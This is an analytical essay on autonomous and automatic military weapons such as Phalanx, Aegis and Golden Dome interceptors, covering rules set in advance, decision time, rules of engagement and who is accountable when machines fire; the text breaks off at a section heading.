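# Machine decisions too fast for human review: advance rules and accountability in military systems

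## Rules set in advance and decisions made by machine

Some weapons fire at targets that no person has picked out. People set in advance what the weapon may shoot at, and someone switches it on. A computer then compares sensor readings with those settings and fires when they match. Armed forces use such weapons mainly when an attack leaves only seconds to respond, especially against missiles. Governments, lawyers and philosophers have argued for well over a decade about what the people involved actually decide and who should be held responsible when the weapon hits the wrong thing.

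On the night of 30 January 2024, Houthi militants in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile towards the Red Sea, and the American destroyer USS Gravely shot it down. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024) reported no injuries or damage and did not name the weapon used. *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (Military Times, 2024) cites a senior defense official as saying that the ship used its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, estimated in Brad Lendon's CNN article *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* that the missile was travelling at about 600 miles an hour, or a mile every six seconds. He thought the gun fired for two or three seconds and destroyed the missile when it was about four seconds from the ship.

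None of these accounts gives the gun's operating mode, and a sailor may have ordered the shot, but the gun can also fire without an order. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) states that Phalanx can autonomously search for, evaluate, track and engage a target, then check the kill. Naval News' op-ed *Close Call in the Red Sea* describes an automatic mode in which the gun finds and destroys targets independently, giving priority to those heading for the ship. The reason for this autonomy is speed. Tierney Kunstmann (2025) explains in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, written for the Navy's research centre at Dahlgren, that such guns exist to respond faster than people can react. In automatic mode, then, a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile without anyone approving the shot.

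### Design time, activation and decision time

Plenty of people have still helped to bring the shot about, most of them long before the missile appeared.

Design time is the period in which people write the rules, build the system, test it and approve it. For Phalanx it began before 1980, when the Navy installed the first one. A legislature votes the money and a defence ministry sets the policy. Engineers turn the policy into conditions that a radar can check, testers try the weapon against practice targets, and a lawyer examines whether the state may lawfully use it at all. In the United States, the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and three to approve them again before fielding. The department waives this review for supervised weapons that shoot at objects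 to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks. A close-in gun fits that description, so the weapons that leave people the least time to react go through the ordinary approval process.

The next step is activation, when a commander decides that the automatic mode suits the particular place and situation, and an operator switches it on. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argues in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that this step distinguishes autonomous weapons from others. A person chooses a target before activating an ordinary guided missile, but activates an autonomous weapon without having chosen one.

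Decision time is the moment when the machine applies the rule to a particular target. "Decision" is a loose term here. The computer tracks an object, compares the object's measurements with the settings, and fires or holds fire. An operator may be watching and may be able to stop the machine.

This division of labour is awkward because it splits up the relevant knowledge. The engineers knew the rule thoroughly but could only guess at the situations in which it would apply. The commander knows the situation, including which friendly aircraft are nearby, but usually understands much less about how the weapon distinguishes one radar track from another. The commander also has not seen the target, because the rule is already running by the time one appears.

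### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. An engagement is the use of a weapon against one target. The American directive's definition is nearly the same but omits "identifies". Other governments use different wording. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs the US Congress, found no definition that states share in international forums, and states at the UN talks have not yet agreed on a characterisation. The American text may also change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

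In supervised operation, also called "human on the loop", the machine acts unless a person stops it. The Department of Defense counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, which seems right, because the supervisor does not select the targets. The supervisor may also have little control in practice. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) classes Phalanx as an "out-of-the-loop" weapon, even though a person can switch it off, on the ground that a human's ability to monitor and react is so far below the machine's.

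Under the US definition, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model, a distinction that can easily become unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. If the swarm then hunts through the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is hard to argue that a person selected them.

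Hardware alone also does not determine whether a weapon is autonomous. The Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. The same drone would be an autonomous weapon under a different standing order. The classification therefore depends partly on a choice that someone can be asked to defend.

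### Rules, standards and three legal duties

A codified rule is a condition, fixed in advance and in terms a machine can measure, that determines what the machine does. An invented example is "engage any object that approaches faster than 200 metres a second on a course passing within 300 metres of the ship". A standard is a legal or moral test whose content people work out case by case. In road law, "no more than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "drive with due care" is a standard. The speed limit is quick to apply and everyone knows what it requires, but it gives silly results when a driver is rushing someone to hospital. The duty of care can allow for that case, but someone has to judge it.

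Conventional fire-control software applies rules, but international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, consists largely of standards. The three legal duties that matter most here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds the states that have joined it.

*Distinction* requires attackers to distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the harm to civilians that attackers should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. The duty of *precautions* requires those who plan or carry out an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive.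 The protocol's definition of "attack" includes violence in defence, so these rules also apply to a ship under fire.

For the gun on the Gravely, distinction is nearly a matter of measurement, because hardly anything civilian flies at 600 miles an hour, low over the sea, straight at a warship. Proportionality is harder to put into numbers. Schuster told Lendon that large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 metres. If a fishing boat lies inside that radius, the danger to its crew is probably not excessive, given that the missile may kill dozens of sailors, but a radar cannot make that judgement. Someone has to make it earlier, when deciding where the ship sails and when to turn on the automatic mode.

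Whether such an earlier judgement is good enough depends on whether the duties bind the machine or the people who use it. *Warfare* holds that a force could not use a machine unless the machine could grasp the context and tell proper targets from improper ones. In Work's view, the law does not let weapons make legal determinations, and people must comply with it whatever tools they use. If Work is right, a device that understands nothing can be lawful if people use it only where its crude condition is accurate enough. The older history of such devices mostly supports this.

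### Preset weapons before AI

The naval contact mine of the nineteenth century already worked on a preset condition. Soft lead horns stuck out of its casing, each with a glass vial of acid inside. When a hull bent a horn, the vial broke, the acid completed a battery, and the current set off the charge. Its makers intended it for enemy warships, but the condition was only that something heavy had pushed against it, so a ferry could also set it off.

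Governments recognized the problem and responded with limits on use. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines forbade states to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them no longer controlled them. Today this rule would be called an operating limit, meaning a fixed bound on target types, area, duration or number of engagements.

Later weapons had better sensors and so could use narrower conditions. The American Mk-24 "Fido", an air-dropped torpedo that first saw combat in May 1943, carried underwater microphones around its middle and steered towards the noise of a German submarine. A person had chosen the submarine, and the torpedo only found its way there. The CAPTOR, a deep-water mine of 1979, went further, as Work describes. It lay anchored to the ocean floor with a torpedo inside, ignored surface ships, and released the torpedo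 when its sonar picked up the sound of a hostile submarine. Work rates the risk of error as extremely low. There was nothing civilian down there to hit, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were and kept away. Almost all the safety came from the place and the planning. (The Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive, so officially the CAPTOR does not count as an autonomous weapon, though it behaves exactly like one.)

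Automatic ship and air defence followed in the 1980s with Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot. By the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, a drone that detected and destroyed enemy radar transmitters. According to Just Security, the Harpy is arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's test.

The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small American flying weapon, was designed to fly out as far as 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles for missile launchers (more if the area was closer), and attack whatever matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but the Defense Department never fielded it because its leaders feared mistaken attacks, especially when the search covered a larger area or lasted longer. The department did accept the CAPTOR, which also chose its own targets, but at sea. On land, civilians move about, so a commander who approves a search knows less about what the weapon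 will meet as the hours pass.

### What learned classifiers change

In all these weapons, a person wrote the condition. Even the target libraries that Work describes are lists that people approved. Software compares them with what the sensor picks up, and an officer can ask whether a given type of vehicle is on the list.

To build a learned classifier, engineers collect thousands of images or radar returns and label them, say, "tank" or "not tank". A training procedure then adjusts the numerical weights of a network until its outputs match the labels. The trained network turns an image into a score. People still write a codified rule for the last step, for instance that the weapon may attack when the score for "tank" exceeds 0.95. But the weights determine what counts as a "tank" under that rule, and nobody wrote them or can tell by reading them which objects will pass. Finding out how the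 weapon treats a tractor under a tarpaulin requires testing it on one, and no test programme covers every case.

The mine's horn was a very poor stand-in for "enemy warship", and a good learned classifier may come much closer to what its designers mean. People also misidentify targets. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and human operators made most of those errors. But the mine's designers knew exactly how their condition fell short, so a navy could plan around it. A learned classifier may make fewer errors, but people find it harder to predict where they will occur.

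It is uncertain how far armies have already gone in this direction. According to Just Security, Russia has been using the V2U attack drone since February 2025. The drone can reportedly select and engage targets using AI, without an operator. CSIS says that no one has yet fielded a completely autonomous drone, though Russia has come closest, but a few pages later it refers to fully autonomous Russian systems in Ukraine. CSIS also wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets to many drones, because that software may select targets well before any single weapon is involved.

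### Causing, being liable and being accountable

Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode shoots down a friendly helicopter because, years ago, an engineer set the minimum speed for a target too low. The engineer, the officer who switched the mode on, the pilot who chose the course, and the gun itself all helped to cause the crash. In this sense, even blameless people and objects can be causally responsible.

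Legal liability is the narrower question of whether a court can punish someone or order them to pay. Serious crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. A machine has none, as *Warfare* notes, and an engineer who made an honest mistake may not have one either.

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear consequences for it, whether disciplinary, criminal, civil or political. A defence minister who had never heard of the speed setting may have to explain it to parliament and resign over it, despite having played no significant part in causing the crash and not being legally liable. An inquiry may also end the officer's career on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction.

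States in the UN talks agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, but this leaves open which human is responsible. *Warfare* suggests that the person who activated the weapon is a better candidate than the weapon itself, but concedes that this may be unfair when the weapon does something its user could not have predicted. In the worst case, which philosophers call a responsibility gap, nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm even though it seems that someone should be.

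The shot from the ship's gun raises two questions. May people delegate such a decision to a rule they wrote beforehand and a machine that applies it? If they may, who is accountable for what the machine does?

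## When there is too little time for a person to decide

The usual argument for letting a machine fire on its own is that nobody could give the order in time. The time available depends mainly on how far away the defender can detect an incoming missile and how fast it flies, so this claim can be tested with arithmetic.

### A missile just above the waves

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar for most of its flight. The distance in kilometres at which it comes into view is about

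d ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. (The constant allows for the atmosphere, which bends radio waves slightly and lets radar see a little past the visible horizon.) For a radar at 16 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 26 km. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, covers that distance in roughly 86 seconds. At 850 metres a second it needs 30.

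The crew cannot use all of that time. Suppose the crew wants to hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship, the ship's interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second, and the radar and computer need 15 seconds to detect, track and classify the missile. These are illustrative round numbers, not figures for a real ship.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| From the horizon to the ship | 86 s | 30 s |
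| From the horizon to 5 km from the ship | 69 s | 24 s |
| After subtracting 5 s of interceptor flight | 64 s | 19 s |
| After subtracting 15 s for detection and classification | 49 s | 4 s |

In 49 seconds, an officer can look at the track, ask whether any friendly aircraft are nearby and give the order. Even if the crew wants time for a second shot and needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor missed, the officer still has about 36 seconds before the first must launch. In four seconds, the officer can press a button but hardly judge anything. There is no realistic chance of a second shot, because the first interceptor would have to launch within a second of the missile's appearance.

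Only some missiles are too fast for a person to decide how to respond. The one that nearly hit the Gravely flew at about 600 miles an hour and would have taken about a minute and a half to cover the 26 km. The four seconds Schuster described were the end of a longer period in which people may have had choices.

The time available depends as much on the radar's height as on the missile's speed. From an aircraft circling above the ship at 3,000 metres, the horizon is about 235 km away, which gives 13 minutes against the slower missile and more than four and a half against the faster one. The aircraft's radar must still pick out a small missile against the echo from the waves. No navy can keep such an aircraft over every ship, so the time available depends partly on what equipment a navy has bought and where it has sent it.

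### A missile whose engine is still burning

The same trade-off is much more expensive in space. An intercontinental ballistic missile burns its engines for about three minutes, then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes before its warhead falls on the target. While it coasts, it can surround the warhead with decoys. Hitting the missile during the burn, called boost-phase interception, avoids the decoys, but the interceptor must be nearby to reach it in time. For missiles launched deep inside Russia or China, the interceptor would have to be in orbit. President Trump ordered work on such a system in January 2025 as part of Golden Dome, a planned shield for the whole United States.

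Frederick Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois who opposes the Golden Dome project, chaired a 2025 study of missile defence for the American Physical Society. In his conference abstract *The "Golden Dome"* (2026), he estimates that a typical solid-fuel missile burns for about 170 seconds and that the defence could not fire in the first 45 seconds or so, even if it fired automatically. It would usually need another 30 seconds or more to confirm that the rocket is an intercontinental missile on an attack course.

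Lamb's seminar talk *Golden Dome* (2026) estimates how much time there is to intercept a missile while its engine is still burning. Sensors need 30 seconds to detect the launch, and computers need another 15 to work out the first part of the trajectory. Identifying the rocket takes 30 more, since it could be a shorter-range missile, a test or a satellite launcher. A Russian missile aimed at Seattle needs to burn for only 150 seconds, so after these 75 seconds the interceptor has 75 left to reach it. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast could hit an American city with a burn of 100 seconds, which leaves the interceptor 25. Lamb calls interception in that time practically impossible.

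The more time people take to decide, the less time an interceptor has to fly, so it must start closer to the missile. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth and cannot wait above a launch site. Nearly all of them are out of reach at any given moment, so the defender needs many of them. Lamb calculates that, with 30 seconds allowed for assessment, covering the continental United States would take 4,000 interceptors against a single missile and 40,000 against ten launched together. Giving people more time would raise these numbers substantially.

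Giving an officer time to decide means a defender needs more interceptors, as a rough calculation shows. An interceptor that flies at 5 km a second for 75 seconds can reach targets about 375 km away. If the officer takes 30 of those seconds to decide, its reach falls to 225 km. The area it covers depends on the square of that distance, so it falls to 36 percent of its original size. The defender then needs about 2.8 times as many interceptors, or some 11,000 instead of 4,000. The real increase is probably larger, because this calculation ignores the time an interceptor takes to accelerate. Lamb's talk gives a possible cost of $1 trillion for building and launching 40,000 interceptors. At that price, the 7,000 or so additional interceptors needed to allow 30 seconds for a decision about one missile would cost roughly $180 billion.

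The number of interceptors needed is uncertain. Lamb's abstract gives 4,000 per missile, but his talk gives about 6,000, partly because the larger fleet would also have to resist attempts to fool it. Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* cites much lower estimates. The Congressional Budget Office estimated about 7,800 interceptors against ten missiles, and Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated about 1,900 for worldwide coverage with an average of two shots at one missile. But the analyses agree that time is important. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) also found, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, that the target's burn time is a key factor in the size and cost of the fleet.

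The attacker can also shorten the time available by using missiles that burn out faster. Lamb mentions the Midgetman, an American design from the 1980s with a 60-second burn. The engine of such a missile would stop before the defence had finished its 75 seconds of detection and assessment, so no number of interceptors would help.

### What officials say about Golden Dome

The people running and advising the programme have described different roles for humans. At a closed industry day in August 2025, officials showed slides that included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" but did not explain what it would mean in practice, according to Defense One's *New Golden Dome details emerge from industry day* (2025). At a separate event nearby, Dan Wald of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton proposed moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would supervise the system. Later that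 month, Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

Serving officials have been more careful. According to Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI*, Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said in early 2026 that AI would help to "present options to decision-makers", which suggests that people would still choose. In August General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said that operators should be able to select the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", and would want more of it as a fight sped up. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) compares this to a dial.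 In September Guetlein said that in peacetime the system could be "100% human-in-the-loop".

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but object that nobody has said who decides when to give the machine more autonomy. Someone has to judge that the threat has accelerated and decide which shots the machine may then take. An enemy might also learn what leads the Americans to give it more autonomy. Gopalaswamy and Dant want people to write these rules in advance and rehearse them. They cite Israel's civil-defence command, where a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human approval. That is a useful precedent for writing rules early, but a mistaken interception is more serious than a false alarm because it destroys somebody's rocket rather than sending people to a shelter unnecessarily.

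The dial has a further problem with missiles in their boost phase. If an attack comes without warning, the dial will still be at its peacetime setting. On Lamb's figures, the officer in the loop then has about 30 seconds, and the sensors need all of that time to identify the rocket. Turning the dial after the launch also takes time. The United States would have to leave the space layer on automatic in peacetime, accept that it will probably miss a surprise attack, or buy many more interceptors.

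This choice may never arise. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reported in May 2026 that orbital interceptors were no longer an essential part of the plan. In August, Guetlein said the Pentagon would decide on production only after competing companies had passed four tests. They had just completed the first.

### Jammed radios and too many targets

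Speed is only one reason for removing people from a decision, and it is easy to confuse with two others. The first is the number of targets. A crew that could comfortably handle one missile in five minutes cannot handle two hundred in that time. An attendee at the 2025 industry day told Defense One that Golden Dome faced "a quantity challenge" as well as "a time challenge", because Russia or China could launch hundreds of missiles where planners had once expected about a dozen.

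More crews would help, up to a point, when there are too many targets, but not when a missile arrives in 30 seconds. People could also approve groups of targets and let the machine assign an interceptor to each. So a force that removes people because there are too many targets has often made a staffing decision. Wald hoped to cut the number of people needed for fire control from a dozen to two, and Holmes said that more autonomy would reduce manning and therefore cost. Those are respectable aims, but they do not show that a person could not have done the job.

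The other reason is that the enemy may jam the radio link, leaving an operator unable to decide even with minutes to think and only one target. This is the main reason for autonomy in the small attack drones that both sides fly in Ukraine. A drone moving at 100 km an hour takes 36 seconds to cover its last kilometre, which is enough time for a pilot with a working video feed to steer it to the target. But jamming is often heaviest near the target, and hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Developers have therefore given some drones software that follows the target over the last stretch after the pilot has picked it.

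A drone of that kind is semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person selected the target. It becomes an autonomous weapon if it loses the link and then searches for its own target, as Russia's V2U reportedly can. A jammed drone does not have to attack, since it could return or crash harmlessly instead. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot stays in control, although the cable adds weight and can snag. For those defending Ukrainian cities, the number of incoming drones matters more than jamming. Russia has sent hundreds of long-range drones in a night, most of them slower than a light aircraft.

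### Does speed compel delegation?

The argument that speed justifies automatic fire is strong for a ship's crew, who do not choose how fast a missile flies. If they insist on approving every shot, they in effect decide in advance to let the fastest missiles hit them, and the lives of the sailors who die as a result also count. The machine's target is an uncrewed missile already on its way to kill people. Over open sea, a rule that lets the machine fire a little too readily at such missiles will probably do less harm than a rule that makes it wait.

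Critics reply that governments help create the shortage of time, sometimes over decades, and so can hardly treat it as beyond their control. A state decides whether to send a ship within range of attack, whether an aircraft with radar goes with it, and whether to spend money on sensors or on more launchers. Its choice of weapons also influences what its rivals build. Lamb expects that American interceptors in orbit would lead others to build missiles with shorter burns, leaving both sides with less time than before.

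Both arguments seem right, but they apply to different people. A captain with four seconds to act has no alternative to the automatic mode, and it would be unfair to blame the captain for using it. The captain's government had years to decide and other options. It may still have chosen well, since escorting merchant ships is a good reason to sail into range and aircraft are scarce. But it has to defend that choice on its merits and cannot use the captain's lack of time as a justification.

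Many failures of air defence also have little to do with speed. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall that in December 2023 drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. Staff detected them but could not tell what they were for, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It had arrived at the same time as a friendly drone, and nobody fired at it. A faster computer would not have given anyone the authority to act in Virginia, and in Jordan it would still have needed a way to tell the two drones apart.

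Speed can justify automatic fire when an attack leaves too little time for a person to decide, no affordable measure would have provided more time, and firing by mistake would do less harm than failing to fire. A close-in gun on the open sea usually meets all three conditions. Interceptors in orbit may not meet the third, because a mistaken shot might destroy a nuclear power's test missile or satellite launcher.

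### How two automated forces could escalate

Such a mistake is worse when the other side also has automatic rules. For example, two navies might be shadowing each other in a crisis. The first has set its ships to shoot down any drone within 5 km. The second has set its shore batteries to fire at the source of any shot at its aircraft or drones. A gust carries one of the second navy's surveillance drones inside the 5 km limit, and a ship shoots it down. A shore battery launches two missiles at the ship. The ship's defences shoot them down, and the ship fires a missile back under a third rule, which permits an immediate strike on any battery that has fired. All this could take two or three minutes. Each machine has worked as intended, and people ashore have died before either government has heard about the drone.

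Neither navy could have found the problem by testing its own software, because the danger comes from how the two sides' rules interact, and each side keeps its rules secret. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). These could stop a second exchange of fire, but a telephone call is unlikely to prevent the first, because officials need longer than three minutes to find out what happened and reach their counterparts. Nobody has the power to halt two navies in the way that stock exchanges can halt trading when automated selling triggers more selling.

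This example is invented, and it depends on a rule that many forces would refuse to write. A gun that fires only at objects already heading for the ship does not start a chain, because shooting down a missile gives the other side's machines nothing new to react to. The chain needs automatic fire at launchers, ships or aircraft with people in them. States can therefore remove much of the danger with an operating limit that confines the automatic mode to incoming, uncrewed objects, though only if the sensors can recognise one. (American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 after mistaking them for missiles.)

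Golden Dome's dial could make this harder. Operators would turn it up as a crisis worsened, when the other side is also most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Lamb warns that cutting decision time to tens of seconds could lead to accidental nuclear war.

### Nuclear launch

Nuclear launch decisions are a hard case for the argument that machines should decide when people have too little time. A missile from another continent arrives in roughly half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner. Detection and confirmation take up part of that time, so a president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed. A computer could decide faster. If a shortage of time were enough to justify delegation, one would expect governments to want automatic launch.

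Some nuclear powers have come close to automating a launch. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on the launch order if its leaders were dead, though by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to act. The nuclear powers have gained time mainly by putting missiles on submarines that an enemy cannot find. A government that could still retaliate a week after an attack has less need to decide in ten minutes. The submarines are expensive, but governments pay for them because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people.

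The comparison shows that governments weigh the time available against the harm a mistake could do, and that when the potential harm is great enough they keep a person in charge even at some military risk. Navies might still need automatic guns, because the four seconds available on a ship are far less than a few minutes.

After Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded their agreement on keeping "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point. National security adviser Jake Sullivan said the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The American wording covers only the decision to use the weapons and does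 not mention the software that detects an attack or advises the president. A president with six minutes to decide and a computer reporting high confidence may have little control in practice.

The November 2026 understanding sounds broader. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) In the same interview, Bessent also gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a ship's gun in automatic mode, but the second probably would not.

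According to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and neither side has explained how it will work.

Without a text, nobody can say what counts as "major" or "involved". Using an automatic interceptor to destroy a Chinese missile over China might well count as major, and Guetlein had spoken of a fully automated setting for Golden Dome three months earlier. Being involved could mean approving each shot, watching a screen with a stop button, or having written the rule a year before. If writing the rule is enough, Golden Dome would comply even on its fully automated setting.

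## How a rule of engagement becomes a machine's instruction

Whether writing a rule in advance counts as making the decision depends on what the people writing it settle at the time. A rule for an American warship starts as a political aim, and several people rewrite it before it becomes a few numbers in a computer. The Navy keeps nearly all the real texts secret, so the strait and numbers in the example below are invented.

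### From a political aim to a setting

Suppose the president orders the Navy to protect merchant ships in a narrow strait without starting a war with the country on its shore. This political guidance gives a captain a purpose but no way to tell which objects to shoot.

Senior officers and their lawyers turn the guidance into rules of engagement, which are orders on when forces may fire. America's standing rules let a commander fire in self-defence at anyone who attacks or shows "hostile intent", meaning the threat of an imminent attack. Hostile intent is a standard that an officer has to infer from signs, such as an approaching aircraft's radar switching from sweeping the sky to following a single ship, which usually happens just before the pilot launches a missile. For this mission, headquarters adds that warships may also defend the merchant ships they escort.

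The captain then writes battle orders for the ship. According to *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide, these should set out the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship and how freely the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf, may release weapons. The slide also recommends including engagement criteria and pre-planned responses to help a crew that must go from peace to combat quickly. In the strait, the captain might order the crew to treat anything fast and low coming from the shore as a missile unless it identifies itself as friendly or civilian.

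Finally, the crew turns the order into a condition that the ship's computer can check:

*If* an object's speed is above 200 metres a second, *and* its altitude is below 100 metres, *and* its range is under 25 km, *and* its heading will bring it within 2 km of the ship, *and* it sends no friendly or civilian identification signal, *then* engage it.

The written condition no longer includes hostile intent or merchant ships. It uses speed, height and course in place of intent, which works as long as nothing harmless in the strait flies that low and that fast. A missile heading for a tanker 5 km away may never come within 2 km of the warship, so the computer will ignore it, although the president's whole purpose was to protect tankers. An officer who checked only that the software carried out the written condition would find nothing wrong.

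A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres a second is too slow to meet the speed condition. If the captain lowers the minimum to 40, the rule covers the drone, but it also covers a low-flying helicopter whose identification equipment has failed. Engineering cannot determine which minimum is correct, because the captain has to choose between the risk of letting the drone through and the risk of firing on the helicopter.

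### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis is the combat system that connects the radar and weapons of American cruisers and destroyers. It first went to sea in 1983. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, explains that once anti-aircraft weapons relied on radar to direct them, crews could no longer control the process by hand, because only computers could do the calculations in time. At the centre of Aegis is a computer called Command and Decision, which follows instructions that the Navy calls doctrine statements. (Elsewhere in the armed forces, "doctrine" means general teaching on how to fight.)

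A doctrine statement is, in effect, an if-then condition like the one above. The Navy does not publish real ones, but it does describe their function. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires a manual to cover the "doctrine management function", which a crew uses to enter doctrine by hand, selecting and adjusting the system's automatic reactions.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, visited the Navy's Aegis training centre for his book *Army of None* (2018). He describes four settings for engagements.

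| Setting | What the computer does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the radar tracks | Prepares the shot and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Completes it, decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Must still act before anything fires |
| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | Can stop it |

Aegis is an autonomous weapon only in its Auto-Special setting, where it operates under human supervision. When a crew demonstrated the settings in a simulator, Scharre timed the manual shot at under a minute. Semi-Auto took less than half as long, and Auto-Special took a few seconds. Even in Auto-Special, nothing could fire until an officer had turned a key that connects power to the weapons.

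A crew can apply different settings to different threats. One doctrine statement might use Auto SM for aircraft, so that a person still decides whether to fire at a target with people aboard, while another uses Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

The ship's own crew writes these statements. Months before a deployment, the officers and senior sailors who work on Aegis meet as a board to study the mission and the intelligence on the region. They recommend statements to the captain, who approves them. Only the captain and, if the captain has delegated that power in writing, the tactical action officer may activate them. Scharre contrasts this with the Patriot crews of 2003, who chose among a few modes whose rules the designers had written years earlier. Part of the design work for Aegis therefore happens on the ship, and the person who approves a rule will usually be there when the machine applies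 it.

Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the training centre, told Scharre that the aim is always "a conscious decision to fire a weapon". In Auto-Special, that decision covers all fast, low, unidentified objects heading towards the ship, and the radar and computer determine which objects meet that description.

The captain also has to rely on measurements that other people designed. Dmitry Filipoff's *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4* reports that the Navy had to update its Aegis and radar doctrines after American warships came under missile fire in the Red Sea in 2016, because the coastal environment affected the equipment in ways nobody had seen in a live engagement. Until then, the Navy's best understanding had come from simulations and from exercises off Virginia and southern California. Heat, humidity and wind change how radar waves travel. Across 20 live-fire exercises, the range at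 which the radar gained a firm track varied by a factor of three or four. The atmosphere can also create false contacts or make a target appear to change direction. Even a clearly written condition on range and heading can therefore produce the wrong result at sea.

### The simpler logic of Phalanx

The Phalanx gun relies on a few checks, whereas an Aegis crew may spend months writing its system's instructions. The Navy does not publish the gun's full logic, but by most public accounts its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its speed is between a minimum and a maximum, and whether it could still hit the ship on its present course or by turning. If all three are true, the gun fires. The crew can adjust the speed limits. The gun does not check for a friendly identification signal, so the crew must keep friendly aircraft out of the way.

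In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2016) calls Phalanx automatic rather than autonomous. He reserves "autonomous" for weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, people remain somewhat uncertain what they will attack and why. This distinction, which the American directive does not make, is useful for accountability because an officer who knows the settings on a Phalanx can largely work out what it will shoot at.

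In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, the Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. A few rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. The gun's firing conditions were supposed to describe a missile, and the accident showed that chaff could also meet them.

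Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems rather than operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. This argument fits Phalanx better than Aegis. A Phalanx crew receives a rule that is nearly all set in advance and can adjust only a few numbers, so it would be unfair to blame the crew for the rest. An Aegis captain has approved the rule's conditions and therefore bears more responsibility.

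### The value judgement in a threshold

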